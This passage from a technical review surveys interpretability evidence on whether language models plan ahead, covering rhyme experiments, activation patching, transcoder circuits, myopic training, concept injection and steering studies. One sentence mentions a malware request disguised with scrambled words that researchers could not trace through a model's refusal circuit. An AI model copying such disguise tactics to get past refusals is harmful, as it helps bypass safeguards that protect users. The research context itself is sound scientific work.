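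But stored information about a rhyme can be a record of the previous line without being a goal for the next one, since both would involve the same sound. A small result from Maar and colleagues helps to distinguish the two. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In 100 couplets with this rhyme, it also tended to be active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second, where no rhyme is due. If the feature only recorded the last sound, it should be active at both. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not especially active at either line break.

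The stored goal in these models seems to be mainly a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models at the line break towards one of two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. In Haiku, by contrast, the features at the line break represented particular words. Aiming for a sound still counts as forward planning, but the model has to choose the word later.

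A model may have a plan even if changing its hidden states at the line break has no effect, because it could work out candidate rhymes at the rhyme word, which already gives it all the information it needs. If Maar and colleagues' evidence from the words in between holds up, small models take the rhyme into account as they write the line, since a model that used the rhyme only at the end would not change those words. They could still be recomputing the goal from the rhyme word each time, so the claim of universality is more plausible for backward planning than for a stored plan. Even then, it may apply only near the end of the line, as Hanna and Ameisen report for couplets in Qwen3 models.

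Maar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads. These heads attend to both the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the next word mainly towards the end of the line. Giving only these heads the outputs they had under steering recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. So even where the line break stores information about the rhyme, the model also attends to the original rhyme word.

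### Few prompts and unnatural states

The 63% for Gemma-3-27B is an average over five pairs of prompts, with individual results from 40% to 90%. Resampling five pairs gives only a rough interval, and these pairs can't show whether the same five heads handle other rhymes. The choice of layer 33 is less of a concern, since patching all layers gave 67%. Ma and Rui scored only the ending of the second line, and the prompts they list already supply its first few words, such as "and hoped that". Their experiment therefore tests forward planning but not backward planning.

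Two controls tested whether the rhyme was just a side effect of disturbing the model. Replacing the hidden state with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other prompt's rhyme. Both controls replaced the hidden state at the rhyme word, not at the line break.

Every edit of this kind also creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. After a patch, the hidden state at the line break encodes the rhyme for "fear" while the text contains "fright". Ma and Rui accept that the model might use the hidden state at the line break only when someone has inserted a conflicting rhyme there.

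*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific way that patching can mislead. Researchers often patch only one direction in a hidden state, hoping to isolate a single concept. The paper shows that such a patch can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers, $(x,0,x)$. The output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect, and the second is always zero in normal use. Suppose we patch a run with input 1, whose hidden numbers are $(1,0,1)$, from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers become $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch gets this output by using the difference between the runs in the first number, which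 has no effect, to make the second number nonzero. This can make it seem that the patch found where the network carries its input, when it did not.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on sentences that end with a choice between two names. Patching one trained direction in the MLP in layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

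Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that other researchers dispute that this pathway is dormant. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the labels in the three-number network are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden numbers turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. One could also say that a component contains two parts that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely in real models, since it would have to be true of nearly every such network between two communicating components.

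Without settling this, researchers can still check any learned direction by comparing its effect with that of patching the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts and each is patched separately, the effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. A part with a larger effect than the whole is therefore not a purer version of the concept, and training a direction to have a large effect tends to select such parts.

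The main experiment on Gemma-3-27B patches the whole hidden state, so this illusion isn't a good explanation for its result. Makelov and colleagues argue that full hidden states are less prone to the illusion than states inside a single component, because everything the model has computed at that position passes through them. Steering vectors and injected features are more prone to it, although a steering vector calculated as a difference of averages is not trained to maximise its effect. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break, 85% to 95% of lines took the new rhyme, compared with 63% for the whole-state patch. The higher rate is not better evidence of a plan, because the prompts were different and the vector was 1.5 times its natural size.

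Researchers can also remove information instead of inserting it. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break or to both in Gemma 3 27B. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both, but it still could when they blocked only one. The regeneration test gave its highest scores when they blocked neither. The line break therefore isn't necessary for the rhyme, but it seems to help the model prepare for it. This result doesn't depend on a conflicting rhyme.

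The same redundancy could hide a stored copy of the rhyme in other models. If the model can get the rhyme directly from "fright" when it generates later words, changing the copy at the line break may have no visible effect. Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3 and Llama-3 show that patching only the line break can't redirect the rhyme while the original word remains available. Patching the line break while also blocking attention from the second line to the rhyme word would show whether the patch can redirect the rhyme without that word available.

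## Tracing planned words through feature circuits

Patching a whole hidden state can show that a position matters, but not which information there made the difference. With feature circuits, researchers split a model's computation on one prompt into labelled parts and estimate how much each part contributed to the next. They can then look for a path from the representation of a later word to the earlier words that lead up to it.

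### Splitting a layer into features

The small neural network in each layer, usually called an MLP, contains thousands of units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate one MLP. It takes the same input $\mathbf{h}$ and predicts the MLP's output $\mathbf{m}$, but it does so through a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$ in which almost every number is zero:

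$$\mathbf{z}=f(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features, so that ideally each feature responds to only one concept. For the Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer.

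Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and listing the words that its output directly makes more likely. They edit it by changing its entry in $\mathbf{z}$ and adding the resulting change in the transcoder's output to the real MLP's output. Setting the entry to zero ablates the feature, and multiplying it by five boosts it.

### From features to a circuit

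Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to connect the features. They replace each MLP with transcoder features and add an error term, which is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce on this prompt. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Next, they hold two things fixed at the values they had in the original run: the attention weights, and the factors that rescale hidden states between steps. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, tokens and error terms. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

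$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct paths between the two, including paths that attention carries from one position to another.

Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "an" (the numbers here are invented). The edge between them is the product, 2. If the other edges add up to 0.6, the "an" feature receives 2.6, and under this circuit, ablating "accountant" should reduce that to 0.6. A feature can also act through chains of other features, so researchers add up its influence over all paths to the output and discard the parts of the circuit with little influence.

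Because a circuit treats attention weights as fixed, it shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The circuit for the next word shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

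The error terms are a second gap. They feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so any path that leads back to one ends there. Without error terms, the largest set of transcoder features for an 18-layer test model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a request for malware disguised with scrambled words. Almost everything active on those words was error, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. A circuit also omits inactive features, even if the model's answer depends on their being suppressed.

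Transcoders can also match an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of edits in the altered model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew in later layers. A circuit is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test by editing features in the original model.

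Transcoders may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through raw neurons and reports results similar to those of one earlier transcoder study. Using neurons avoids training an extra network, although they are generally harder to interpret.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with the correct article, "a" or "an", a model needs some information about the noun that follows. Their test set has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of sentences calling for "an" in which the model writes it.

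Recall for "a" was above 0.8 in all five models, but the results for "an" depended on model size. The table also shows how many planning features were active at "is". Hanna and Ameisen call a feature a planning feature if it directly promotes the planned noun or its first part, or if the noun appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most.

| Qwen3 model | Recall of "an" | Planning features active on "an" sentences |
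|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None: always predicted "a" | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | In between, rising with size | Many when the article was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many in both cases |

The smaller models fail even when they can work out the answer. In a second task, the models had to complete sentences about animals, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The small models could do the subtraction, but they wrote "are" before "1" because they didn't use the number to choose the verb.

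In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features at "is" activate features that promote the start of the word "accountant". These activate features that promote "an", and the model writes "an". To test this path, Hanna and Ameisen ablated the planning features in sentences where a model had chosen the correct article, and boosted them fivefold where it had chosen the wrong one. When the correct article was "an", ablation made it less likely and boosting made it much more likely. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". Since "a" is the more common article, a model can presumably predict it without using the planned noun.

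They repeated both edits on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Ablating random features sometimes hurt performance, as almost any damage might, but boosting them did not improve it. The boosting result is therefore the better evidence, because general disruption is unlikely to correct a wrong article. Boosting the original features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these models have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it.

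Most of the planning features' influence passes through intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by editing the planning features while freezing all the other features, which blocks every indirect effect. The edits then had much weaker effects, and boosting the planning features reduced performance as often as it improved it. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the output of the "accountant" feature might happen to resemble the model's internal vector for "an" and so promote both words directly, without any reasoning from noun to article.

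A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that writing "an" would begin that word rather than prepare for a later one. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same pattern. The models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, and the edits affected only the "is" sentences. I think this answers the objection for "is", but it leaves open how much of the result for articles comes from familiar phrases.

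The edits measured effects on the article, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the same features can produce the noun. They boosted the features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This fits the finding that the features don't promote articles directly and suggests that the link from noun to article depends on the sentence. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, so any goal of writing it usually had less influence than the preceding text.

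The results in other languages are mixed. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, recall of the less common "la" never rose above 0.6, and the models had few planning features to edit. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten sentences, and the measure word changed as expected in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved these rates.

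### Couplets and short phrases

In all these tasks the planned word comes almost immediately after the word that depends on it. Couplets require a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines to complete as couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

They then traced circuits for 100 successful rhymes per model. One couplet reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through, features for the approaching end of a line become active. Attention then brings in features for the sound of "stayed" from the end of the first line, and these eventually lead to "laid".

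A circuit with fixed attention can't establish the middle step, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it separately. Boosting the end-approaching features made most models rhyme early, by more than two words, and suppressing them reduced the rhyming rate on these couplets from 100% to below 20%. Redirecting just five attention heads away from the first line also reduced the rate, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less.

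To look for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning. But they made the edit at the rhyme word, so it may only change which sound the model later looks up. Their circuit supports that reading because it returns to the first line late.

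To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to supply it while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the words in the steered lines led up to that rhyme, the model should have completed those lines with it more often than the original lines, but it did so about equally often for both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the two largest models it changed them more than random sampling did, but the new words didn't clearly suit the new rhyme any better than the original words.

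Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3 and found signs of backward planning. Their results may differ because they removed the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen kept it. When the model can still get the rhyme from the first line, a small hint in the second may have no visible effect.

A few of the circuits did contain features for a particular word before the model wrote it, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Another included "a recurring dream" after boosting. The dream example is the better example of preparation, since "in the" could precede almost any noun.

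Larger models produced the steered word more often and adapted the words before it more often. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had earlier words that led up to it. The features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen are rather uncertain about this mechanism, and suggest that the models may simply promote familiar phrases that end in the word.

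### A search for planning in Gemma 2 2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed a procedure for labeling each case as planning or improvisation. They studied Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but rebuild the same activations they split into features. To count as planning, a feature $f$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ must meet two criteria.

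The first is future-token encoding. When the researchers convert the feature's output vector $\mathbf{w}_f$ directly into token scores, a later word, the goal, must rank among the top few in the vocabulary. The second is precursor influence. The researchers steer against the feature by subtracting $\alpha\,\mathbf{w}_f$ from the hidden state at that layer and position, then let the model write the text again. For some strength $\alpha$, the edit must change the next token under study, change at least one word between that token and the goal, and remove the goal from the text.

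Testing every feature would take too long. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations (the paper's figure of 4.2 million is too low by a factor of ten). The search therefore proceeds in stages:

1. Find a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token when all others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
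2. Keep those that promote a word the model writes later, and group them by layer, position and word. A group has about 50 members.
3. Suppress each group as a whole and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, work backwards to the earliest position where suppression still removes the goal.
5. Test the remaining features immediately before the goal word. If they affect it only there, label them improvisation.

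Some cases go into a "can't say" class. If the goal word is already in the prompt, a feature that promotes it may just reflect the earlier mention. If suppression makes the model write nonsense, the goal word may have disappeared because the edit broke the model. In one program, suppressing features for a minus sign produced line after line of quotation marks.

Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The search found no feature group that met both criteria at any earlier word. Nainani and colleagues then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand and found features for speech sounds and for compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same line. This is a plausible reading of one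 couplet, though Jacopin's work on the same model suggests that it commits early in a different way.

### Planning and improvisation in short programs

Nainani and colleagues also ran the search on 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solves. The search labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. It gave the other 36 neither label, so these counts don't show how often the model plans.

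In one problem, the model has to form the largest number from a list of digits, and its program begins with `digits.sort()`. A feature promoting "sort" is active just before the model writes "digits". Suppressing this feature made the program begin with `max_num = 0` instead, and it never sorted the list and failed its tests. Like the noun after an article, "sort" is close by, only two tokens beyond the next one. In another example, the planned token is eight tokens away. After `sorted(marks`, the model writes a comma and then instructions to sort by the item at index 1. Suppressing features for "1" made it close the bracket instead.

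A third example is much less convincing. The model has to compute tetrahedral numbers and writes the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Nainani and colleagues trace its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the request "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But the model hasn't read "tetrahedral" at that point, so the feature can't be a plan for this formula there. A feature can evidently pass the search without being a plan, at least at the earliest position the search reports. The appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1" rather than "2". If that isn't a misprint, the goal appears in both the prompt and the altered program, and the case fails the paper's own criteria.

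The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The difference is unlikely to be chance, even with so few problems (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.016), but the planning problems may simply be harder. The base model's failures are more informative. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it write the correct one. On the digits problem, it planned for "max" and never sorted. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

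Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is compatible with this. The base models they tested were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", while only the instruction-tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably. They attribute the difference to training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

### Plans that these searches can miss

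Both searches target features tied to a particular word. A plan to end a story with a reconciliation, or to refuse a request after some preliminary remarks, may not correspond to any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows the plan to be for a concept, and they suggest tracing a circuit back from a direction in the hidden state that represents, for example, refusal, though researchers would have to find that direction first.

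Even when rhyming, a model can plan a sound rather than a word. For example, Maar and colleagues found a feature for words rhyming with "night" at the line break in Gemma 2 9B. The carrot circuit in Gemma 2 2B also contained sound features, but such a feature meets the first criterion only if it happens to rank "habit" near the top. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) likewise points out that a search starting from features that promote a rhyme word can find only plans visible through those features.

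A plan may also be spread over many features. In a multi-laboratory review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe open models that rhyme with "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-ent" with others for "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". They don't know whether the models work this way or the transcoders split one feature into several. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem in Haiku, where no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during". Grouping features helps only if the search identifies each member of the group. The choice of transcoder also matters. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports effect sizes that differ by six orders of magnitude between transcoders.

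Finally, Nainani and colleagues require that a plan change the next token under study. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, the new line still began "His hunger was". That plan would fail the test at "His" and pass only at the fourth word, where "like" became "a". Running the search at every word, as Nainani and colleagues did for the carrot couplet, solves this problem. But their model always wrote its most probable token, so a plan that raised the probability of "a" from 0.80 to 0.95 would leave the text unchanged and go unnoticed. Hanna and Ameisen measured probabilities and could have detected it. And if suppressing a feature early removes the goal but leaves the words in between unchanged, the procedure can classify the feature as improvisation, even though it would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning.

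## Whether a plan is stored or worked out again at each word

Suppose researchers find "rabbit" in a model's hidden state at the line break and again at "like", the fourth word of the second line. Attention heads at "like" may have read it from the line break, or the layers at "like" may have worked it out again from "carrot" and "grab it", which are both still in the prefix. We can't determine which happened from finding the word at both positions, even if it also appears at every position in between.

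### Changing an earlier state and keeping the text

Activation patching can separate the two. Researchers run the model twice on the prefix that ends in "His hunger was like", and in the second run they replace the hidden state at the line break, $\mathbf{h}_b$, with another one, $\mathbf{h}'_b$. They then compare the probability of some word $w$ at a later position $t$:

$$\Delta_t(w)=\log p(w\mid x_{\le t},\mathbf{h}_b)-\log p(w\mid x_{\le t},\mathbf{h}'_b)$$

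For example, if the probability of "a" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, $\Delta_t$ is 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the model either recomputes its goal or stores it elsewhere.

The timing of the edit also matters. If researchers make it before the model processes "His", the states at the words in between can incorporate the change and pass it on. If they swap only the line break's entries in the cache after the model has processed "His hunger was", the states at those three words still carry any information they took from the original. An edit that works early but not late would mean that the model had copied its plan forward and was reading a newer copy, so a late edit at the line break would miss a plan that was still stored.

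Researchers can also block later positions from attending to the line break. This is cruder because it cuts off access to everything stored there and shifts that attention to other positions.

If replacing the state at the line break has a large effect, that state may contain the planned word, such as "rabbit", or only the information needed to work it out, such as the sound of "grab it". Swapping in a state from another first line changes both, so the output would change even if the model worked out "rabbit" again at each word. A better test would change the planned word and leave the other information intact.

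The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to this. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The first line still mentioned the carrot and ended in "grab it", so a model that worked out its ending again at each word should still have arrived at "rabbit". The line Haiku wrote without the edit also begins "His hunger was", so the edit at the line break did not change the text until the fourth word.

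This is good evidence for a stored plan, but it comes from one couplet, and strong suppression might do more than remove the goal. If it pushes the state far enough away from "rabbit", the state could act as a signal against that word at later positions. In Gemma-3-27B, an edit at the line break also redirects the rhyme, but the model seems to store mostly a sound, so it would still have to work out the word later.

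### Preparation and by-products

Later positions can use an earlier state only if training has led the model to put useful information there. In 2024, Wu and colleagues measured how much of this information comes from pre-caching and how much from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model prepares for later tokens in a way that makes its prediction of the next token somewhat worse. Breadcrumbs are information the model computes to predict the next token that also helps it predict later ones.

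"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests for pre-caching, in which a model computes information early for use at later words, by training myopic models. Myopic training treats earlier hidden states as fixed numbers. Training on an error at "rabbit" can therefore improve how the model reads the hidden states at an earlier line break, but it can't train the model to prepare anything there. The myopia gap is the resulting extra loss compared with an ordinary model, and it measures how much the ordinary model gains by pre-caching.

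They first used their sine task, which is very hard without preparation. With probability $p$, the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs. Otherwise, it must output the current input. The table gives the losses of two-layer models, divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
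| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The model nearly solved the task with ordinary training, but with myopic training it did little or no better than always predicting zero. Linear probes found the sine of the current input in the ordinary model's first layer. A linear probe can't compute a sine itself, so the model must have computed it. The model learned to compute these sines even at $p=0.01$, where there is a 90% chance that it never needs a given one.

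On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability on geometric average. A model that could read nothing from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens the current prediction. They trained another model only to predict the next token, using the trained ordinary model's states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

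They then compared Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they no longer considered it negligible at 2.8 billion. But these runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The larger ones may have kept some preparation that myopic training hadn't yet removed, which would make the measured gap too small. Or the switch to myopic training may have disrupted them more, which would make it too large. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the runs provide little evidence about preparation over longer distances.

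These results are less relevant to stored plans than the names suggest. Later positions use earlier states whether the useful information there was pre-cached or is a by-product, so neither explanation favours recomputation. A pre-cached sine is also an input to a later calculation rather than a goal. "Rabbit" at the line break hardly helps to predict the next word, "His", so it looks more like pre-caching than a by-product. However, Rofin and colleagues showed that shared weights can also put a feature at positions where it has no immediate use.

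Wu and colleagues trained their language models only to predict text. Post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant, may change how much the model settles in advance. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models open-ended prompts and found that post-trained ones had largely settled on a topic before writing the first token, while pretrained ones had not. When the researchers wrote the start of an answer on a different topic, the model's next-token probabilities became more spread out.

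G. and Lindsey call the settled topic a cached intention. The wider spread alone is equally consistent with a recomputed intention, because a model that derived its preferred topic from the prompt at every token would also assign a low probability to the substituted opening.

### Answers that depend on altered states

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) edited the cache while keeping the text fixed, although they were studying introspection, not planning. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a fixed first exchange and, while the model computed its cache for that text, added a steering vector for a concept, such as love or death, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

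When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could read its earlier states, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered the accuracy of the answers from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The altered states also contained information about which concept had been used to alter them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick that concept from a list of nine and read its preference from a late layer. With the best of 24 prompts, this preference shared 1.66 bits with the true concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model's preference was correct almost every time for programming and never for cats or bread.

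Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and the injection barely changed answers to obvious factual questions. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection made "yes" up to 25.8 percentage points more likely. With some prompts, this increase was larger than the increase on the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be general uncertainty, though that wouldn't explain how the model could identify the concept.

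This shows that later positions can use information that is in the cache but not in the text, and any stored plan would require this ability. It doesn't show that models store plans in the cache, because the researchers supplied the concept and the model used it to answer a question about its past rather than to choose words to reach a goal.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic is closer to planning, because it concerns a word that the model might have intended to write. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. The experiment had four steps:

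1. Write an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. This is called prefilling.
2. Ask the model whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.
3. Repeat the run with a vector for "bread" added to the hidden states at the sentence, before the prefilled word.
4. Compare how often the model disowns the word.

Lindsey ran this on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at five injection strengths. The models accepted the word as intended more often with the matching vector than with no vector or one for a random word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed some. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer. Adding the vector after the prefilled word, at the question about it, had no similar effect, so representing bread while answering isn't enough to make the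 model accept the word as intended.

A model could check whether it meant a word by working out from the sentence what it would have said, or by retrieving the prediction it had already computed before the answer. Lindsey notes a range of possibilities in between. The injection shows that the altered states matter, but it doesn't show that the model retrieved a stored intention, because the injection changed how the model represents the sentence itself. If those states now represent bread as well as a painting, a model that worked out again from the sentence what it would have said would also arrive at "bread".

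Lindsey checked whether the models could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten it. A model could pass this check even if the injection had changed the sentence's associations. Editing only the state immediately before the answer, where the model predicts its next word, would be a more direct test.

Lindsey made each vector from hidden states recorded just before a model started talking about the word. This favours the stored intention, because the vector may represent being about to say "bread" and not just the subject of bread. Even if it does, the intended word is the next one, so there are no words in between for the intention to shape, and the result can't show backward planning.

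G. and Lindsey add that models' explicit reports of prefilling depend on a mechanism that operates only right before the report. The model therefore seems to work out that a word was an accident when it is asked, even if it reads earlier states to do so.

### A model that returns to its question

A stored goal could also help a model return to its task after something has disrupted it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B practical questions and steered its activations towards an unrelated feature at every token it wrote. In one case, the question was how to calculate probability and the feature was for body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then a mostly relevant explanation.

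The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the restart also improved the answer. Four smaller models improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

The off-topic words are in the prefix, so the model could restart in response to them alone, without having kept its goal internally and compared it with what it was writing. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled unsteered runs with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers.

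| Condition | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic text prefilled, no steering | 7.0% to 13.5% | About 95% |
| Same questions, steering throughout | 2% to 3% | About 50% |

In the unsteered runs, the steering could affect the hidden states only through the words it had produced. Those words were enough to trigger a restart, and restarts were more frequent than in the steered runs.

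After the restart, the model stays fairly close to the topic even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues compared 447 such episodes with two alternatives. When they steered the model with no earlier text to help it, its writing had a mean relevance score of 8.7. When they first gave it an on-topic passage as long as the text after the correction, the score was 30.4. The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery.

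The other half could have causes other than a stored goal. The wording of the correction may help, since a sentence admitting a mistake gives the model more information about what should follow than an ordinary on-topic sentence does. The comparison also favours the natural corrections, because the researchers selected episodes in which the answer improved.

Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while doing the same to random features did not reduce it. The self-correction features therefore seem to play some part in restarts, but the model could compute them again at each token from the question and the text it had written.

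The experiment is weak evidence that the plan was stored rather than recomputed. The question stayed in the prefix, and the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, so the hidden states at the question were intact. The model could have read a stored goal from those states, or worked out again what the question required.

### A model's own text and its apparent plans

If a model works out its plan again at each word, the plan may change as the text grows. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe such a process as Bayesian inference. At each step, the model weighs every possible continuation $s$ by how probable it was to begin with and how well it fits the text so far, $I^{(t)}$:

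$$P(s_t\mid I^{(t)})\propto P(I^{(t)}\mid s_t)\,P(s_t)$$

According to them, a model is less certain how to continue text written by people than text it wrote itself, so its early plans are unreliable and soon change. The plan becomes stable as the model's own words fill the prefix.

Yan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model guessed the heights of 60 random adults in a row, always choosing the most probable token, and repeated this from 69 different starting heights. The researchers then used a linear regression on the hidden state at each comma to predict the guess eight tokens later, which is three guesses ahead. The share of variance the regression explained rose along the sequence, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and towards 1.0 for Qwen.

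The rise could simply mean that the sequences became more predictable. G. and Lindsey found that at low sampling temperatures, even a pretrained model's uncertainty about its next token falls as it writes. A model that always picks the most probable token might repeat a few heights, and anyone who saw the earlier numbers could then predict the later ones. The rise can count as stronger planning only if the regression beats a predictor given just those earlier numbers. Each regression also used several thousand coordinates but only 69 sequences, so it could fit chance patterns, though this alone wouldn't explain why the fit improves later in the sequence.

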